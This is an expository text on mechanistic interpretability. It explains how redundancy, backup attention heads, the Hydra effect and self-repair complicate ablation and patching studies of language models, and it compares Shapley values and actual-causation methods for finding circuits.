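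Units that cancel each other can look more important individually than they are together. For example, if two units have equal activations and opposite outgoing weights, removing either one can change the output a lot, but removing both changes nothing.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 small. They replaced attention heads' outputs on the indirect-object task with their values on prompts in which no name repeats. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference between the two names by an average of 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced. A single number can't describe the influence of these 118 heads, because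 its sign depends on whether the circuit is intact.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found behaviour similar to that of backup heads in a language model trained without dropout. The model has 7 billion parameters and is from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Wang and colleagues, who first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, had suspected that dropout produced them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which may well teach the network to cope with missing parts.

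The study measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. It is roughly the change from removing the layer while holding every other layer's output at its normal value. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also takes away information that later layers use.

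When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer often added more to the top answer's logit than before, and some late MLP layers that normally reduce that logit reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would then have a total effect of only about 0.6.

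McGrath and colleagues don't know why a model would learn this, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when some components fail, but they have not tested the idea.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several model families, using text like that in the training data. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair partly offset the removal of many heads in later layers. The amount varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to the repair on any one token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

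Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides its internal vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller number S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head in the last layer with nothing but this step after it, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ

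where Δ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 15, Δ is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the result is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in length has hidden more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

Self-repair can also come from cancellation. If a later neuron cancels 70 per cent of what a head adds to a logit, and stops doing so when the head is removed, the logit falls by only 30 per cent of the head's direct effect. Self-repair may therefore often be a side effect of how a network computes rather than a learned safeguard.

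Rushing and Nanda argue that the problem for circuit research is limited. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, repair is usually incomplete, and importance is so unevenly distributed that an important component can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but they accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, which circuit researchers usually study.

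*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that, on the indirect-object task, removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowers that name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads then rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

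### When patching and ablation disagree

We can patch in two directions. We can put a component's value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, which tests whether the network needs the component's normal value. Or we can put its normal value into a corrupted run, which tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. In the network with two copies of x, patching either copy changes the output by 0 in the first test and by 1 in the second.

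Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two results an interaction effect, because it measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The interaction effect is large for one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Inserting the head's normal output into corrupted runs raised the logit difference by an average of 2.575, the largest gain for any head. Replacing its output in normal runs lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop.

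Heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Replacing their outputs did damage, but inserting their normal outputs into corrupted runs had almost no effect, because the heads that use this information were still receiving corrupted values from elsewhere. Ranking heads by only one of these tests would therefore miss some that the other identifies.

The interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers respond almost linearly. The results are consistent with this. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two tests' rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium with the non-repeating prompts.

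*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that patching and ablation can disagree even when no components interact or compensate for one another. Its idealized network sums the contributions of several components and decides by the sign of the total. Component i contributes cᵢ(A) and cᵢ(B) on two inputs, A and B, that should get opposite decisions. Patching the value from A into a run on B changes the total by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B), while ablating the component on B changes it by −cᵢ(B), and neither change bounds the other.

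For example, suppose the total is a constant 0.5 plus three components, each of which contributes 1 on A and −0.5 on B. The totals are 3.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching any one component from A into B raises the total on B by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the decision. Ablating any one component changes the total to 2.5 on A and −0.5 on B, so neither decision changes. We might conclude that every component controls the decision if we only used patching, or that none of them matters if we only used ablation.

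Whether an ablation looks harmless can depend on the choice of distance. If we measure the change in the total instead of the decision, ablating a component has a maximal influence of 1 over the two inputs. But in the network with two copies of x, ablating one copy leaves the output exactly the same, so no distance would detect the ablation.

Experimental support for the dissociation between patching and ablation is limited. In a small transformer trained on a synthetic task, patching one MLP layer's output flipped 85 per cent of decisions, while ablating the weights behind it caused errors on 43 per cent of inputs. The effect of ablation was smaller but still substantial. The search also found only one component whose patch was sufficient to flip decisions, so this was not a case of several redundant components.

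### Two kinds of redundant cause

Philosophers encountered these problems long before anyone ablated a network. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, an event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. Ablation applies the same test to a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, shows how the test can fail, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw caused it to break.

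This is overdetermination, and the two copies of x are an instance of it. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air, it is preemption. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, although it would have broken anyway. The backup unit B is in Billy's position, and Mueller classes the backup heads in GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect as preemption too. (Lewis knew that his test was too strict and extended it to chains of dependence.)

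Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination. A researcher who has found one component can remove it and see which others become important. With overdetermination, removing any single component has no noticeable effect, so the researcher has no first component to work from. But Mueller says nobody has yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes at least a small difference.

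Mueller argues that the examples with broken bottles apply to networks even though influence in a network is a matter of degree, because researchers usually turn it into a yes-or-no question by keeping only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold. If two neurons push a later unit to the flat part of its activation curve, removing either one may have too small an effect to pass the threshold. Accepting a few missed components is also risky, because networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, which would make the errors systematic.

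Mueller recommends both removing components when they are active and activating them when they are not. This finds the copies of x, but it does not find B if the inserted values come from other inputs, because B is zero on all of those inputs.

### Removing components together

Removing P and B together shows that the network relies on the pair, but it is hard to know which components to remove. GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP layers form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. Larger sets may matter too, since the indirect-object task has three main heads and eight backups, and there are about 10⁴⁷ subsets in total. Certified searches for the smallest circuit use blocking sets, and the number of candidate blocking sets grows in the same way.

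*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this computation by starting from a known set of heads. It measures the effect of removing each remaining head, both with that set present and with it absent, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the set is absent. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of heads. Starting from the three name-copying heads, it detected the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. Starting from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score averaged 0.40, so the method depends on having the right starting set.

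It also works less well when nobody has documented the backups beforehand. In twelve further cases, the heads whose effect grew tended to be the ones that carried out the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results raise further doubt about what counts as a backup. Of the four documented backups that most resemble the main name-copying heads, three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. The effect of one of the four less similar backups grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed. The researchers inserted values from other prompts instead of zeros and scored only the difference between two names, so the list of backups may depend on the substitute values and on the distance used to measure the change in output.

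Even with unlimited computation, joint removal has two problems. The effects of components in a set can cancel, so a joint effect of zero does not prove that the components are idle. A large joint effect does not show which components were needed, since removing an irrelevant component along with P and B would give the same result. Replacing many components at once also makes it more likely that unfamiliar values will disrupt the network.

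### Averaging over all sets

Shapley values combine the results for all subsets into one number per component. They come from cooperative game theory, which uses them to divide a payoff among players. If we ablate every component and then restore them one at a time in a random order, a component's Shapley value is the average change in output when we restore it. Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this to neurons.

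When x = 1, restoring either copy of x first raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½ and no longer looks unimportant. The values also add up to the effect of removing everything.

The same calculation gives P and B ½ each. Restoring either one alone gives an output of 1, since B takes over when P is missing. Shapley values are therefore the same for two active copies as for an active unit and its idle backup. They also shrink as redundancy increases. If a hundred units could each do the task alone, each would get 0.01, the same as a unit that adds 0.01 to the output whichever other units are restored.

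Averaging can also hide a component whose effect changes sign. If the indirect-object circuit is one player and the other 118 heads are another, restoring the 118 heads raises the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is already restored and lowers it by 1.08 when it is not. Their Shapley value is (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18, which is close to zero even though restoring them changes the logit difference by more than 1 in both cases.

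An exact calculation requires one run for each subset of components, or about 10⁴⁷ runs for the 156 in GPT-2 small. In practice, researchers sample random orders, which estimates the average well but can miss a rare combination in which a component has a large effect.

### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles preemption correctly. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of variables X is an actual cause of an outcome in a particular case if three conditions hold:

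- X had its actual values and the outcome occurred.
- Changing X would have prevented the outcome, if we may also hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When x = 1 and the outcome is an output above ½, setting P to zero does not prevent the outcome by itself, because B takes over. But B was actually zero, so the second condition lets us hold it there, and the output then falls to 0. P is therefore a cause. B is not a cause, since activating it would only raise the output. With the two copies of x, changing one never prevents the outcome but changing both does, so the pair is the cause.

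Some experiments on language models already hold other components fixed in this way. McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's direct effect by holding every other layer at its normal output, and they suggest that actual causation may be a useful framework for the Hydra effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three name-copying heads and then held the eight backups at their normal outputs, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57.

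Finding actual causes means searching over both the variables to change and the variables to hold fixed. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, do this with interval propagation and branch and bound, which verifiers also use. For each candidate cause, every other variable either stays at its actual value or responds to the change. The algorithm leaves most of these choices open, which gives a group of possible combinations, and computes a range of network outputs that covers them all. If the whole range gives the original outcome, the algorithm discards the group. If the whole range gives a different outcome, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group on one of the open choices.

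In their example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and any score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. Changing the applicant's high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if we hold the applicant's unsecured debt at its actual level. Otherwise, in their causal model, removing the negative cash flow creates unsecured debt, which keeps the score high.

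These causes are among the inputs, and someone has to supply the causal model that connects them. The method does not intervene on hidden units. It also handles only binary variables, because continuous ones require first deciding which changes to allow and what makes a cause minimal. Extending the method to hidden components would require answering both questions, since a network's activations are continuous.

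The other obstacle is computing time. Strobel and colleagues found all the minimal causes within three minutes in every test with up to 28 variables. Trying every combination stopped working above 20 variables. With 34 variables, every run timed out. In the worst case, the number of groups to check grows roughly as 3ⁿ for n variables, which is about 10⁷⁴ for 156 components.

Even a complete list of actual causes would cover only one input at a time, and it would not suit every purpose. It would correctly omit B when explaining why the network gave its answer. But someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about B, because the behaviour would continue if only P were removed. Removing P and B together is the better test for that purpose.

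### More than one correct circuit

Redundancy also means that a behaviour may have more than one circuit. In the first network, keeping a and setting b to zero reproduces the output exactly on both inputs, and so does keeping b and setting a to zero. Both circuits have a certified error of zero, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works. Strobel and colleagues similarly found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 per cent of completed runs.

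Redundancy also occurs in trained networks. A network with two hidden layers of two units each, trained to compute XOR, is small enough for researchers to list all its circuits. Several circuits give the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these do not contain one another. Different circuits can have the same number of connections, so counting connections does not determine which to prefer. Adding noise to the inputs or moving them far outside their usual range did not clearly separate the two best candidates. Interventions on units inside the circuits slightly favoured one of them, but pushing units outside the circuits to extreme values made both fail.
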